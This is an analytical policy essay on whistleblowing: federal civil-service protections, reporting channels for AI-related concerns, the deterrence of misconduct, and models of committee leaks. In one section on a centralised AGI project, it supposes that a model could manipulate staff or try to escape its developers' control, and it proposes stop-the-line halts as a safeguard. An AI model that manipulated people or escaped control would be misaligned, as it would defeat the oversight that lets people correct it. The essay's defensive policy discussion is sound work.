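Since 2026 some career officials have been unable to take retaliation complaints to OSC. In February the Office of Personnel Management, which sets civil service rules, created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for jobs that influence policy. Officials in this category lose their right to appeal to the board against dismissal, and the 1989 act's protections exclude policy-making positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). On 3 June Trump ordered close to 8,000 positions reclassified (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*), and agencies had a week to carry out the order (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

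Each agency must now write and enforce its own policy against retaliation. Under the model text in the Office of Personnel Management's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026), these employees may not seek corrective action through the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). Scott Kupor, director of the personnel office, defended the change in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*, saying, "The whistleblower protections are there." The administration argues that agencies must be able to remove people who obstruct lawful orders. POGO counters in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that protection without an independent enforcer is "merely symbolic".

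POGO's argument is stronger, because an agency that dismisses someone for reporting misconduct has an obvious reason to find that it did nothing wrong. Few of the roughly two million civilian employees are affected so far, but those who are affected are unusually well placed to see misconduct. The government's guidance covers jobs that involve handling unpublished rules and policy proposals, so it could easily include the people who write an agency's rules for using AI or review its plans for a new model.

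Unions and PEER have challenged the policy in court. In a separate dispute, the administration based dismissals directly on the president's constitutional powers. Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October that those dismissals violated civil service law (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). A higher court could still disagree, especially after *Slaughter*, although that case concerned agency leaders rather than ordinary employees.

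The table shows who handles a complaint of retaliation from each group.

| Who reports | Main protection | Who handles a retaliation complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian employees | Whistleblower Protection Act | OSC, then the board and federal courts |
| Officials in Schedule Policy/Career | Their agency's own policy | The same agency |
| Intelligence staff | Presidential directive and later statutes | Inspectors general, then usually the agency's head |
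| Military personnel | Military Whistleblower Protection Act | Inspectors general, then military authorities |
| Contractors' employees | Contractor statutes | Inspector general and agency head, then federal courts |

### Disclosures about AI and government data

POGO's survey of whistleblowing since January 2025 includes no official who disclosed the misuse of an AI model. In the closest case, an employee of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, had broken into government systems and taken personal information about American workers. Someone then left a threatening note on his door with photographs of him walking his dog, apparently taken by a drone.

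As POGO describes it, his complaint was about who took the records and didn't mention an AI system. A similar report could expose misuse of AI if someone had used the records to train a model or to pick out workers for investigation. An official who notices a large transfer of data may not know what the recipient plans to do with it, but she can still report the transfer if it breaks a privacy rule and leave investigators to find out whether a model was involved.

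One group's survey can't show how common disclosures about AI are. Inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel keep many reports confidential, and a complaint about an intelligence agency's model would probably stay classified. An official might also describe a problem with an AI system as a wrongful denial of benefits or an unlawful search, and nobody would then count the report as one about AI.

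### When the government is also the customer

Employees of AI companies may hesitate to report to an agency that uses their employer's models. Suppose an engineer learns that her company overstated the accuracy of a model it sold to the Defense Department for identifying people in surveillance footage. The official who oversees the contract could demand a correction or cancel the order. But he may have recommended the model, and his colleagues may already depend on it. If no good replacement exists, he has a reason to accept the company's assurances.

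An agency can also be too eager to believe a report. If it is arguing with the company over price or over which uses the contract allows, a weak safety allegation gives it leverage. Officials could then exaggerate the engineer's warning and reveal enough detail for her employer to identify her.

Secrecy makes it harder to find a neutral person to report to. California's attorney general has no stake in a defence contract, but the engineer can't lawfully send him classified test results, and SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity anyway. The Office of Special Counsel generally can't help a contractor's employee who suffers retaliation. The department's inspector general is a better choice than the contract official because the inspector general didn't choose the model, but can be dismissed by the president who wants it in use. A congressional committee whose staff have security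 clearances is further removed from the purchase, though its members may have a major supplier in their districts.

Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring an agency that uses a company's models to pass any serious report about that company to an inspector general at another agency. That inspector general would need staff who understand AI and would still be part of the executive branch, but would not have to admit that their own agency had bought a faulty product.

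### Reporting inside a centralised AI project

If the government took over the development of artificial general intelligence, it would be developer, customer and supervisor at once. Hastings-Woodhouse bases several of her proposals for such a project on existing systems for urgent warnings and technical dissent.

For urgent warnings, she suggests adapting CRITIC, a network that US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials to threats. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Any official could write a message, and the NSA sent it to all the recipients at once. In an AI project, contractors would need the same right, because they might be the first to see a model behave dangerously. Sending each warning to all recipients at once would also prevent managers from holding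 it back.

Her dissent channel would follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three considers an employee's technical objection. Ideally, the panel members have relevant expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal their decision. Because the panel must reach a decision, the process suits disputes about whether a test result is safe to ignore.

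She would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately. The colleague designated to carry out the instruction would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt in a report to the internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the project's board would have the final say. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

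Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a halt and a review team decides quickly. The disruption from honest mistakes seems tolerable, however. If 200 people each called one needless hour-long halt a year, a continuous training programme would lose 200 hours, or about 2 per cent of its time. Restarting could add to that, but an hour's delay is worth accepting if a model might be trying to escape its developers' control.

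Whistleblower law may not protect people who use dissent channels. OSC has called the question "untested", so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to include these channels explicitly. She would also relax the contractor statute's requirement of a "substantial and specific danger", so that an employee would need only a reasonable belief that her disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help an engineer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model will escape, since a court might not call that danger substantial. Almost any disclosure could meet this test, so it would be sensible to apply it only to disclosures made to recipients who can keep secrets.

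These proposals have a constitutional problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board legal authority to block the project's next step, and would require a supermajority before the project could train a model, use it internally or give it new permissions. She published this proposal in September 2025, nine months before *Slaughter*. A board that controlled a government project would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could probably dismiss any member who voted to stop it. Congress could make quiet dismissals harder by requiring the board to send its votes and any dissents to the intelligence committees.

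### Disclosing state secrets

The case against unauthorised disclosure begins with officials' lack of authority to decide what becomes public. Voters choose a government, the government decides what to keep secret, and an unelected official who gives a classified document to a newspaper overrides that decision. She also knows only some of the relevant facts, and a surveillance programme that looks abusive to an analyst may have safeguards she has never heard of. If she is wrong, she can't take the document back, and foreign intelligence services will read it too. An inspector general or a congressional committee can examine the same document without exposing sources.

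This argument is strong as long as the official recipients are willing to act. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, took his concerns to his superiors, inspectors general and congressional investigators, with little effect, before he spoke to a reporter. The government later charged him under the Espionage Act, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour.

Sometimes the officials designated to receive whistleblowers' reports have already approved the conduct. A secret court had authorised the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an analyst who reported it to them would have told them nothing new. No report through the approved channels had stopped the programme. After Snowden revealed it publicly, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale, and Congress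 voted within weeks to end it.

But Snowden also took documents about foreign intelligence operations, and the phone-records ruling does not justify revealing those. Delmas regards the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism, but thinks it can be justified if the person reveals information that the public ought to know and limits the harm. By that standard, if the proper recipients had refused to act, an official could have good grounds to reveal that an agency uses a model to choose targets for unlawful surveillance, but not to publish the model's weights or the names of the people it selected.

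Even a justified disclosure would probably be a crime. Courts have not let Espionage Act defendants argue that the public benefited from what they revealed. Journalists are at risk too. The FBI searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home during a case against one of her alleged sources. POGO supports a bill named after Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. The bill would prevent the government from using the Espionage Act against journalists and other members of the public, and give whistleblowers charged under the act stronger rights in court.

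## Whether the threat of exposure deters misconduct

An institution that expects a disclosure may drop a plan before there is anything to report. The misconduct this prevents is the deterrent effect of whistleblowing. The institution's decision can take the same form as the insider's. It goes ahead if

G > dL

where G is what it gains from the misconduct, L is what exposure would cost it, and d is the chance of exposure:

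d = a[1 − (1 − p)^n]

The part in square brackets is the chance, calculated earlier, that at least one of the n people who know will disclose. The new term, a, is the chance that people who can punish the institution believe the disclosure.

Suppose G is 100 and L is 1,000, so that a 10 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter the institution. If each person who knows has a 0.2 per cent chance of disclosing and every disclosure is convincing (a = 1), the institution is deterred once 53 people know. If only half of disclosures are convincing (a = 0.5), it takes 112 people. If one in ten or fewer disclosures are convincing, no number of people is enough, because d is always smaller than a.

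It takes a larger penalty to deter an institution when fewer people know about its misconduct. When a is 1, a loss of about 116 is enough if 1,000 people know, but the loss has to be about 2,550 if 20 know.

The condition assumes that the institution keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure also wiped out the gain, 48 people would be enough instead of 53. The condition also treats the institution as one person, but an executive has more to gain and less to lose than the company if their bonus depends on a launch date and they expect to have left before anyone finds out. Deterrence depends on how likely executives think exposure is, and their estimate may be far from the true chance.

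### Evidence from accounting and tax

Deterrence is hard to measure because misconduct that never happened leaves no record. Counting detected frauds doesn't help much, because a reward scheme could both raise the count by producing more tips and lower it by deterring fraud. Researchers therefore look for signs of misconduct in accounts, tax payments or bills, and compare organisations under a greater threat of exposure with similar ones under a smaller threat.

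Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied companies that had already had a whistleblower. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, his sample was 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, which also handles many retaliation cases. After the complaints, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies with no known complaint. The difference lasted for at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

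Wilde's explanation is that, after a complaint, executives realize regulators may look more closely. But POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that the companies in his sample had been significantly more likely to misreport beforehand, and companies with unusually bad accounts in one year often have better ones later anyway. Comparing them with other companies corrects for this only if those companies' accounts were equally bad at the start. Auditors may also have contributed to the improvement, since Lee and Qin found that companies facing whistleblowing allegations paid significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance.

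Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested whether the threat of exposure deters fraud at companies that mostly had no whistleblower. They studied the whistleblower rewards that the SEC introduced in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rewards covered all listed companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group, and Berger and Lee used state laws to find one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that rewarded people for reporting financial fraud against the state, which could include fraud at a listed company if the state's pension fund owned its shares. Companies in those funds' portfolios already faced the threat of a paid whistleblower, so Dodd-Frank should have changed their behaviour less.

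Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* reports that the data covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. Berger and Lee measured the probability of fraud with the F-score, a formula based on warning signs in a company's accounts, such as low-quality accruals (income and costs recorded before any cash changes hands). After the rewards began, the probability fell by 12 to 22 per cent at the newly affected companies relative to the others, depending on the statistical model.

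These are proportions of the original risk, not percentage points. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint, 17 per cent, with Dyck and colleagues' rough estimate that 11.2 per cent of large listed US companies are committing fraud. On those figures, the rewards prevent fraud at about 1.9 per cent of companies, and about 9.3 per cent still commit it.

An F-score measures how suspicious a company's figures look rather than counting frauds, so an executive who knows which figures look suspicious could lower the score without stopping the fraud. The estimates also vary. Berger and Lee found that the state laws had reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5 per cent, while Lee's earlier dissertation put the reduction at 7 per cent. Berger and Lee did not assess what the reward scheme costs, although they found no effect on audit fees. Still, the state laws with stronger financial incentives deterred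 more fraud, as one would expect if executives were responding to the threat.

The best evidence that fear of exposure alone can deter misconduct comes from Israel, which introduced a scheme for tax whistleblowers in February 2013. Amir, Lazar and Levi (2018), in *The deterrent effect of whistleblowing on tax collections*, found that collections rose significantly even though the scheme itself brought in little or no tax. Collections rose in industries with a high risk of evasion but not in those with a low risk. They also rose among corporations, which report their own income, with little or no effect among employees, whose employers report it for them. A general economic recovery would probably not have produced this pattern. The effect was temporary, and collections fell after reports that the scheme was ineffective, presumably because evaders no longer expected to be caught.

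Other estimates are larger. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. He compared spending on the types of care involved in the lawsuits with spending on similar types that were not. He estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence. But he chose the four categories with the largest recoveries, so a typical lawsuit probably deters less. Some of the savings could also come from doctors becoming afraid to bill for legitimate treatment.

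Whistleblowers Blog's *Study finds immense deterrence effect from tax whistleblower law* reports that a New York law raised state tax revenue by 7.7 per cent, or $281 million a year. These figures imply previous revenue of about $3.6 billion, a small part of what New York collects in taxes, so the percentage must refer to only some of its taxes.

A disclosure at one institution can also threaten others. In February 2008 it became public that Heinrich Kieber had leaked customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein. Johannesen and Stolper (2017), in *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing*, found that Swiss banks associated with tax evasion lost 2.2 per cent of their stock market value within four days. Investors apparently expected the leak to frighten tax evaders, but the fall in share prices doesn't show whether it did.

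### Publicity and workplace safety

Workplace safety is closer than accounting to what worries staff at AI companies, because it concerns physical danger. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after OSHA publicised a company's misconduct, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 per cent. The increase was larger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or received news coverage, and in counties where employees had stronger protections and OSHA did less monitoring. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

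Publicity of this kind raises p. If p rose by 15 per cent in the example above, 46 people rather than 53 would be enough to deter the institution. But it is hard to tell how much of the fall in injuries was due to deterrence. Inspectors may have found more hazards and ordered employers to fix them, and the press release may have frightened employers directly.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI

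All these studies concern conduct that the law already forbids and that investigators can check. Releasing a model that some staff think is unsafe may break no law, and experts may disagree about the danger. Both problems lower a.

L may also be too small. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million can't by itself deter a company that gains more than that from misconduct, even if exposure is certain. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under the same rule a single SB 53 fine would earn a whistleblower nothing. Because the fine is so small, most of the loss would have to come from customers, investors, staff and lawmakers. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that allegations of financial misconduct reduced companies' share prices by an average of 2.8 per cent relative to the market over five days, and by 7.3 per cent if the allegation was about earnings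 management (manipulating the accounts to improve reported profits). For a company worth $1 trillion, a fall of 2.8 per cent is $28 billion, or 28,000 times the maximum SB 53 fine. But investors sell after such an allegation partly because the company's profits may be lower than it claimed. If they learn that a company cut a safety test short, they might conclude only that its next model will be released sooner, which would give them no reason to sell.

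Executives who commit fraud usually know that it is fraud, but an executive who shortens a safety test may believe that the test was unnecessary, or that losing to a less careful rival would be worse. She may also expect the public to agree. If she thinks that winning the race is worth more than any penalty, even certain exposure won't stop her.

A deterrent that works well against fraud could be too weak for rarer and graver harms. Reducing accounting fraud by 17 per cent greatly benefits investors, because fraud is common and each case does limited damage. Reducing a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe by the same proportion would still leave an 8.3 per cent chance.

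The threat of exposure should work best on the safety promises that SB 53 turned into legal duties, because an employee with the right records can show that the company broke the law without proving that a model is dangerous. For the threat to deter misconduct, regulators would also have to act on such reports often enough for executives to notice. Enforcement can weaken even in established fields. In November 2026, Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog linked to an article headlined "SEC Enforcement Cases at Record Low".

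### How companies reduce the chance of exposure

A company threatened with exposure can make exposure less likely instead of behaving better. One method is to give employees a financial reason to stay silent. Fortune (2017) describes a study of 663 companies that faced lawsuits for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. During the periods of alleged misreporting, these companies granted 14 per cent more stock options than companies that had not been accused. Share prices often fall after an accusation, so employees with options can lose money if a colleague speaks up. The companies may have had other reasons for granting options, such as a shortage of cash for salaries. Equity makes up much of employees' pay at AI companies, so they have the same incentive to stay silent, even if nobody intended it.

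Managers can also reduce n by sharing less information. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. In it, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who can then fix it or report it to outsiders. With a moderate reward for reporting, managers share what they know, and employees fix most defects and report some. A very large reward makes a report so likely that managers say nothing, so employees can't fix the defects or report them.

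A simplified example shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose a manager who tells an employee about a defect gains 10 if she fixes it and loses 40 if she reports it. The manager will tell her only if the chance that she reports it is below 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, employees fix 85 of every 100 defects and report the other 15. If a larger reward for reporting raises the chance to 25 per cent, managers stop telling employees about defects, so none are fixed or reported.

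The key assumption is that employees learn of a defect only if a manager tells them. At AI companies, a tester often sees an alarming result before her manager does. A manager could still cancel the test or assign fewer people to it, so rules that require certain tests and a record of the results would reduce the problem. A regulator could also pay rewards only for reports of defects that the company knew about and failed to fix, which would give managers a reason to tell the people who can fix them.

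Zheng's example is Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty devices. Her secrecy made the problem harder for employees to piece together, but she had a strong reason for it with or without whistleblower rewards. There is also little sign that the SEC's rewards have reached the level at which reporting collapses. Tips rose steadily over the programme's first ten years and totalled more than 52,000, according to Chicago Booth.

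### Distorted internal messages

Managers who keep sharing information may be less truthful. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who has $1 of the company's money. He invests some of it in a project and commits misconduct by diverting the rest for his own benefit. He then privately tells an employee how the project is going, and she plans her work accordingly. She can also leak a rough version of his message to investors. The larger the reward for leaking, the more effort she puts into making the leak accurate.

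The manager's pay depends on the share price, so a larger reward affects him in two ways. Investors learn more about the project, which makes diverting money more costly to him, so he invests more. But investors also give more weight to the leak, so he gains more by exaggerating to the employee, expecting her to pass the exaggeration on. Her work is then less suited to the project's real state.

The table shows what the model's equations imply when every quantity except the reward and β equals 1. Here β is how much it matters to the company that work fits the facts.

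| Reward | Amount invested | Company's expected value, β = 1 | Company's expected value, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $0.56 | $0.54 | $0.53 |
| 1 | $0.66 | $0.57 | $0.49 |
| 3 | $0.77 | $0.59 | $0.40 |

The manager diverts less money as the reward grows, whatever the value of β. When β is 2, however, the company's value peaks at a reward of about 0.56, and a reward of 1 leaves the company worse off than no reward. A study could therefore correctly find that rewards deter misconduct and still miss the harm to the company. An AI developer probably has a high β, because a team that relies on an overly optimistic account of a safety test may build the next model on a mistake.

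The result depends on the manager's interest in the share price. If his pay depended only on how the project turned out, he would have no reason to exaggerate. An employee who can open the test results herself also relies less on what he tells her. Banerjee and colleagues suggest requiring more informative public disclosures. In their model, investors then rely less on leaks, which reduces both the misconduct and the exaggeration. If the manager can exaggerate in public too, closer scrutiny of his public statements has the same benefits.

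There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice. Banerjee and colleagues cite a finding by Bowen and colleagues that companies accused by whistleblowers are more likely to have unclear internal communication. But unclear communication could just as easily be why employees took their concerns outside the company.

### When reports become too common

The threat of exposure also loses force if the people who receive reports stop acting on them. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, shows how this can happen even when every report is true. In its model of American courts, a lower court may rule against the known views of a higher court, and a judge who disagrees can alert the higher court by writing a dissent. The higher court can't tell how serious the violation is until it reviews the case, and reviews take time.

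If the judge dissents only in serious cases, her dissent gives the higher court a strong reason to review the case. If she also dissents in minor ones, the average dissent is about a less important case, so the higher court reviews a smaller share of dissents. The lower court then has less to fear and disobeys more often.

With the values in the paper's numerical example and cases spread evenly across the range, a lower court without a potential dissenter obeys in about 27 per cent of the cases in which the two courts disagree. If a judge is willing to dissent in the most serious 55 per cent of those cases, the higher court would review 36 per cent of her dissents. That is enough to make the lower court obey in all of the cases in which she would dissent, so she never has to dissent. If she is willing to dissent over every violation, the higher court reviews only 26 per cent of her dissents,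 and the lower court obeys in 35 per cent of the disputed cases.

Even a judge who shares the higher court's views and considers the burden of reviews will dissent too often. By the time she decides, the lower court has already ruled, so she considers only whether this case deserves a review. She ignores how her habits affect what the lower court expects.

The same thing could happen to an agency that receives reports about AI companies. If more protection doubled p from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent but the flood of minor reports cut a from 1 to 0.5, the chance of exposure with 53 informed people would fall from 10.1 to 9.6 per cent. The institution in the first example would then go ahead.

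The problem exists because a review takes a lot of work and a dissent doesn't show how serious the violation is. An agency could reduce it by hiring more investigators, or by asking for logs and test results that let staff rank reports quickly. Beim and colleagues suggest that judges might build a reputation for dissenting only in egregious cases. Most employees report at most once in a career, so they can't build such a reputation, but a lawyer who represents many whistleblowers could.

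### Protection and effort

Legal protection can also affect how hard people work. *Whistleblowing* (Ting, 2008) models a government agency in which an employee chooses how much effort to put into a project, and her effort determines the project's quality. Her manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline her. She can reveal the project's quality to a politician, who can reverse the manager's decision. A law that protects her from punishment makes it easier for her to do so, but it also weakens the manager's ability to make her work hard.

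If the manager tends to reject projects, protection is always beneficial, because it stops him from discouraging effort. If he tends to approve them, the loss of effort may outweigh the value of the information, and the politician may do best to ban whistleblowing. Suppose that without protection ten of every 100 projects are bad, and the manager approves them all. If protection made staff so careless that 30 were bad, whistleblowers would have to stop more than 20 of them for the public to benefit.

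Executives who are racing to release an AI system tend to approve projects, so AI companies may resemble the case in which protecting whistleblowers can do harm. But the model assumes that staff work hard largely because they fear discipline, which is doubtful for engineers who hold valuable equity and could easily find another job. The harm from one dangerous release could also far outweigh some lost effort.

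American whistleblower laws also leave employers some power to discipline a protected employee for poor work. The high standard of proof may make managers reluctant to use that power, but a manager who has kept honest records of the employee's work since before the employee reported anything should be able to meet it.

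## How the threat of leaks changes a committee's decision

The manager in Banerjee and colleagues' paper exaggerated to an employee who might leak what he said. Committee members face a similar problem with one another. They often disagree about a plan, and a member who is outvoted may still be able to stop it by leaking what she heard. This possibility can change what members say and how they vote, even if nobody leaks.

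In March 2023 Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, complained on television that someone had leaked an early draft of his ministry's plan to ban oil and gas heating. He said the leaker wanted to undermine confidence in the government. Sebastian Fehrler and Volker Hahn recount in *How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions?* (The Journal of Politics) that after three months of contentious debate, the coalition sent parliament a substantially different bill. The draft revealed no wrongdoing, so leaking it was not whistleblowing.

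*Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2020) contains the most detailed analysis of such leaks. It presents a mathematical model in which each member decides whether to leak, and tests the model in a laboratory. In an earlier model, from *Committees with leaks* (Ghosh and Roy, 2015), leaks are accidents that reveal the committee's votes with a fixed probability.

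### Three experts and two vetoes

Fehrler and Hahn give the example of a trade agreement that may help one industry and hurt another. Suppose the industries are farming and manufacturing, and a third group, the public sector, gains tax revenue if either does well. The table shows how many points the agreement would be worth to each group, using the numbers from the paper's "high quality" scenario.

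| Kind of agreement | Chance | Farming | Manufacturing | Public sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours farming | 40% | +15 | −5 | +5 |
| Favours manufacturing | 40% | −5 | +15 | +5 |
| Harms everyone | 20% | −27 | −27 | −27 |

An agreement that favours either industry is beneficial overall, worth 5 points to the average group. But nobody knows at first which kind of agreement it is, and signing it without finding out would lose the average group 1.4 points in expectation (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 27 = −1.4).

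A committee of three experts, one from each group, therefore examines the agreement. Each expert wants the best result for her own group. Each has a 50 per cent chance of finding out which kind of agreement it is, whatever the others find out. An expert who knows can prove it to her colleagues or keep quiet, but she can't lie. An expert who doesn't know can't prove that she doesn't know.

The experts all decide at the same moment what to reveal to one another. They then vote on whether to recommend the agreement, and two votes are enough. The final decision belongs to two other people, one from farming and one from manufacturing, and either can veto the agreement. What these decision-makers learn depends on the rules:

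- Under secrecy, they see only the committee's recommendation.
- Under transparency, they also see what each expert revealed and how she voted.
- Under the threat of leaks, the committee meets in secret, but after the vote any expert who knows what kind of agreement it is can tell the decision-makers anonymously. A leak costs the leaker 2 points and each of the other experts 1 point, for example in lost prestige.

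### Why good projects fail without a leak

If the decision-makers learn what kind of agreement it is, they always reject it, because every kind hurts at least one of them. This would change if the winners could compensate the losers. For example, if farming could credibly promise 6 of its 15 points to manufacturing, both would gain and neither would use the veto. Fehrler and Hahn assume such deals are impossible, since the winners might break their promise once the agreement was in force.

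Suppose the committee's discussions are truly secret and the agreement favours farming. If the farming or public-sector expert knows this, she tells the committee, and the two of them outvote the manufacturing expert. If neither knows, nobody speaks up, and both take the silence as a good sign, because anyone who knew that the agreement harmed everyone would have said so. For an uninformed public-sector expert, silence reduces the chance that the agreement is harmful from 20 to about 11 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.45), which makes it worth recommending. The committee therefore recommends every beneficial agreement. It recommends a harmful one only if none of the three experts knows it is harmful, which happens one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

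The decision-makers accept these recommendations because about 97 per cent of the agreements the committee recommends are beneficial (0.8 ÷ 0.825), and each decision-maker is as likely to be on the winning side as on the losing side.

If the manufacturing expert knows that an agreement favours farming and the committee recommends it anyway, she can leak that information, and the manufacturing decision-maker will veto the agreement. She loses 2 points by leaking but avoids a loss of 5.

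A farming expert who discovers that the agreement favours farming keeps it to herself, because sharing it would give the manufacturing expert the information she needs to stop the agreement. The public-sector expert keeps quiet for the same reason. But if the manufacturing expert has found out for herself, she tells the committee, to show that she can block the agreement. Her colleagues could outvote her, but she would then leak, the agreement would fail anyway and each of them would lose a point. So they vote against it, and she has no reason to leak.

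This pattern is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. No leak ever occurs in it, but an agreement that favours farming now passes only if the manufacturing expert hasn't found out, which is half the time. The same reasoning applies to agreements that favour manufacturing. Everyone wants to stop harmful agreements, so the experts still reveal them immediately, and one in eight of them passes, as under secrecy.

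Fehrler and Hahn call the result a status quo bias, a tendency to reject changes, including good ones. Overall, the chance that an agreement passes falls from 82.5 per cent under secrecy to 42.5 per cent under the threat of leaks. The average group's expected gain falls from about 3.3 points to 1.3, and the threat prevents no additional harm.

Formal transparency has the same effect through a slightly different mechanism. The manufacturing expert reveals an agreement that favours farming so that the manufacturing decision-maker will veto it, and the other experts keep quiet. If nobody reveals anything, both decision-makers follow the vote of the public-sector expert, who doesn't favour either industry. A beneficial agreement again passes half the time and a harmful one an eighth of the time.

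The paper charts its predicted adoption rates without giving the numbers, but they can be calculated from its three propositions. The text also says that committees were predicted to adopt harmful projects at different rates under secrecy and transparency. This seems to be a mistake, because the propositions imply a rate of one in eight under both.

### When secrecy can be worse

The model has other equilibria, some of them absurd. For example, all three experts could always vote yes because no single vote would change the result. Fehrler and Hahn impose several conditions to exclude such cases, but two reasonable equilibria remain under secrecy in their "low quality" scenario.

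In this scenario the winning industry gains 12 points and the losing one loses 10, so a beneficial agreement is worth only 1 point to the average group. If uninformed experts vote no when nobody speaks up, secrecy produces an average gain of 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 under the threat of leaks. If they vote yes instead, secrecy produces an average gain of only 0.125 points, because too many harmful agreements pass.

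An uninformed expert may vote yes because her vote decides the result only if the other two experts disagree. When nobody has spoken up, an expert votes no only because she privately knows that the agreement favours the other industry. The agreement must then be beneficial overall, so voting yes is sensible whenever an uninformed expert's vote is decisive. But if every uninformed expert reasons this way, the committee also approves harmful agreements that none of them has investigated successfully. Secrecy is therefore usually, but not always, best even in Fehrler and Hahn's own model.

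### What happened in the laboratory

Fehrler and Hahn tested the model on 270 students, 90 under each set of rules. The students played in groups of five, with three advisers and two decision-makers. The projects were identified by colour instead of industry. After three practice rounds, everyone played ten rounds of each scenario. One round from each half of the session counted for payment, at 20 cents a point.

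The table compares the share of all projects that the groups adopted with the share implied by the model.

| Scenario | Secrecy | Threat of leaks | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, predicted | 82.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| High quality, observed | 59% | 29% | 18% |
| Low quality, predicted | 60% or 82.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Low quality, observed | 38% | 22% | 9% |

In both scenarios, groups showed a clear status quo bias, adopting far fewer projects when information could leak. Under secrecy, they also adopted fewer than predicted, partly because adoption required both decision-makers to follow the committee's recommendation, and sometimes one did not.

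Advisers shared 68 per cent of their signals about good projects under secrecy, 53 per cent under the threat of leaks and 52 per cent under transparency. Sharing changed in the predicted direction, but not for the predicted reason. In theory, under the threat of leaks, only advisers who would lose from a good project reveal their signals about it. But in the high-quality scenario, students playing advisers who stood to lose revealed only about 18 per cent of their signals, while those who stood to gain revealed 56 per cent and impartial ones 53 per cent.

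Because so many advisers revealed good projects, their opponents had many opportunities to leak. At least one adviser leaked in 47 per cent of the rounds with a good project, although the model predicts no leaks. After a leak, the decision-makers almost never followed a recommendation to adopt. The bias in the laboratory came largely from actual leaks and the vetoes that followed, and much less from advisers staying silent. The experiment is good evidence that letting members leak can stop good projects, but weaker evidence that the threat alone does so.

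People with more experience, such as directors who have served together for years, might behave more as the model predicts than students in a 90-minute session did. The share of advisers who revealed that a project would benefit them fell by 16 percentage points between the first five and the last five rounds of a scenario, which suggests that they were learning. Fehrler and Hahn calculate that keeping this private would have raised the chance of adoption by 7 percentage points in the high-quality scenario and 10 in the low-quality one.

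Some students also passed up leaks that would have benefited them. When an adviser knew that a recommended project would hurt her but help the others, someone leaked only about 60 per cent of the time, and this rate didn't change with practice. Fehrler and Hahn suggest that some advisers were reluctant to block a project that was good for the group. The cost of leaking may also have put them off.

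The results gave less support to the claim that the threat of leaks is equivalent to transparency. Groups adopted significantly more projects under the threat of leaks than under transparency, because decision-makers who could see individual votes responded only to the adviser on their own side. A yes vote from that adviser raised the chance that the decision-maker would vote yes by about 62 percentage points, while the impartial adviser's vote made no detectable difference. As a result, one decision-maker usually blocked the project when the two partisan advisers disagreed.

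In the abstract of their Journal of Politics article, *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, Fehrler and Hahn (2023) claim the equivalence only for the probability of supporting a new policy, and they say that the experiment confirms it. The working paper's adoption rates of 29 and 18 per cent fit that claim poorly.

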